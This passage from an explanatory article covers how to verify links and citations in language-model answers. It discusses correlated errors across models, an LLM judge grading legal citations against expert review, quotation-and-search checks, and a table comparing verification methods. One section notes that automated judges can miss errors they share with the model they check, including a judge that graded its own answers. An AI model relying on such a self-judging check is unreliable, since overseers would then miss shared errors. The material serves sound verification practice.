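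Manrique and colleagues also conclude that the models collectively know the answers, because for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. This doesn't follow, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Open questions can be answered wrongly in many more ways, so chance matches should be rarer, but five models still invented 104 package names in common. Models also make similar errors when forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in 568 forecasts correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

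Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model's answer lists Teyssier as the author of GADGET-2 and another's lists Springel, at least one answer is wrong, and the reader knows which link to look up.

### Checking against the source

Only a record can confirm a link, but in an automated support check, a language model reads that record. These checks are most useful when answers cite real sources in the wrong place, as they often did in the Colombian study.

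GPT-5.4 graded 5,140 citations of laws and other legal rules in the models' written answers. It marked 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real but wrong for the claim, and 1.6% as non-existent. By this count, checking only whether each citation existed would have caught about one in 29 of the bad ones.

A legal expert and two students then checked a sample of the judge's decisions without knowing its verdicts or which model had written each answer. For answers that cited a rule, they agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether the answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The judge never flagged an answer whose citations they considered sound, so every disagreement must have involved a bad citation that it missed. The judge was therefore more reliable when it flagged an answer than when it passed one.

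A judge can also share the errors of the model it is checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. In the Colombian study, GPT-5.4 had the best citation score, 90.3% correct, but it was also the judge. The risk should be smaller when the judge has to rely on a supplied passage instead of recall.

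Asking the model to quote the supporting passage makes the check easier for a person. It takes three steps:

1. Ask for the exact words that support the link and where they appear.
2. Search the source for those words. If they are not there, the model has invented or altered the quotation.
3. Read the sentences around them, and check that they connect the same two things as the claim.

The third step is essential because an accurate quotation can still fail to support a claim. A model asked to show that GADGET-2 is an adaptive-mesh code could quote the words "more recently also with adaptive meshes (e.g. Bryan & Norman, 1997" from Springel's paper. But the full sentence is about mesh-based codes in general, and Springel goes on to explain that GADGET-2 uses particles. A text search would find the quotation, but someone would have to read the whole paragraph to see that it doesn't support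 the claim.

### Which check to use first

The table lists the checks roughly in order of how long they take per link. The order can change, since reading a manual that is one click away may be quicker than generating and grouping ten sampled answers.

| Check | Cost | What it catches | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence check | One search | Invented papers, people and packages | False links between real things |
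| Comparing a reference's fields with a record | One database lookup | Wrong authors, titles, years and identifiers | A correct reference cited for the wrong claim |
| Internal probe | One answer, once trained, and access to the model's internals | Guesses that vary | Stable errors |
| Asking a second model | One more answer | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, plus grouping | Guesses that vary | Stable errors |
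| Quotation and text search | One more answer, plus the source text | Invented quotations | Real quotations taken out of context |
| Automated support check | A model reads the source | Real sources that do not support the claim | Subtle mismatches, and errors in the source |
| A person reads the record | Minutes or longer | False links of every kind, if a good record exists | Errors in the record itself |

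Reading an answer to see whether it seems right is the easiest check, but it is close to useless. Across 11,055 written answers in the Colombian study, how well an answer addressed the question had almost no correlation (0.08) with how correct it was.

For the GADGET-2 sentence, the first two checks would reveal no error. "Teyssier 2002" in a reference list would lead to a real paper with correct details, and only its title would show that it is about RAMSES. The next three checks would help only if the model's answers varied or another model gave a different answer. Reading two abstracts and one paragraph of a methods section is enough to settle all three links about GADGET-2, so going straight to the records is quicker in this case.

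A long answer may contain dozens of links, and few readers will look up every one. It makes sense to start with the links that a decision or calculation depends on, and to use the quicker checks to decide which of the others to look up. If a link is still "not found" after a search of the records that should contain it, it is safest to leave it out or say that it is unconfirmed.
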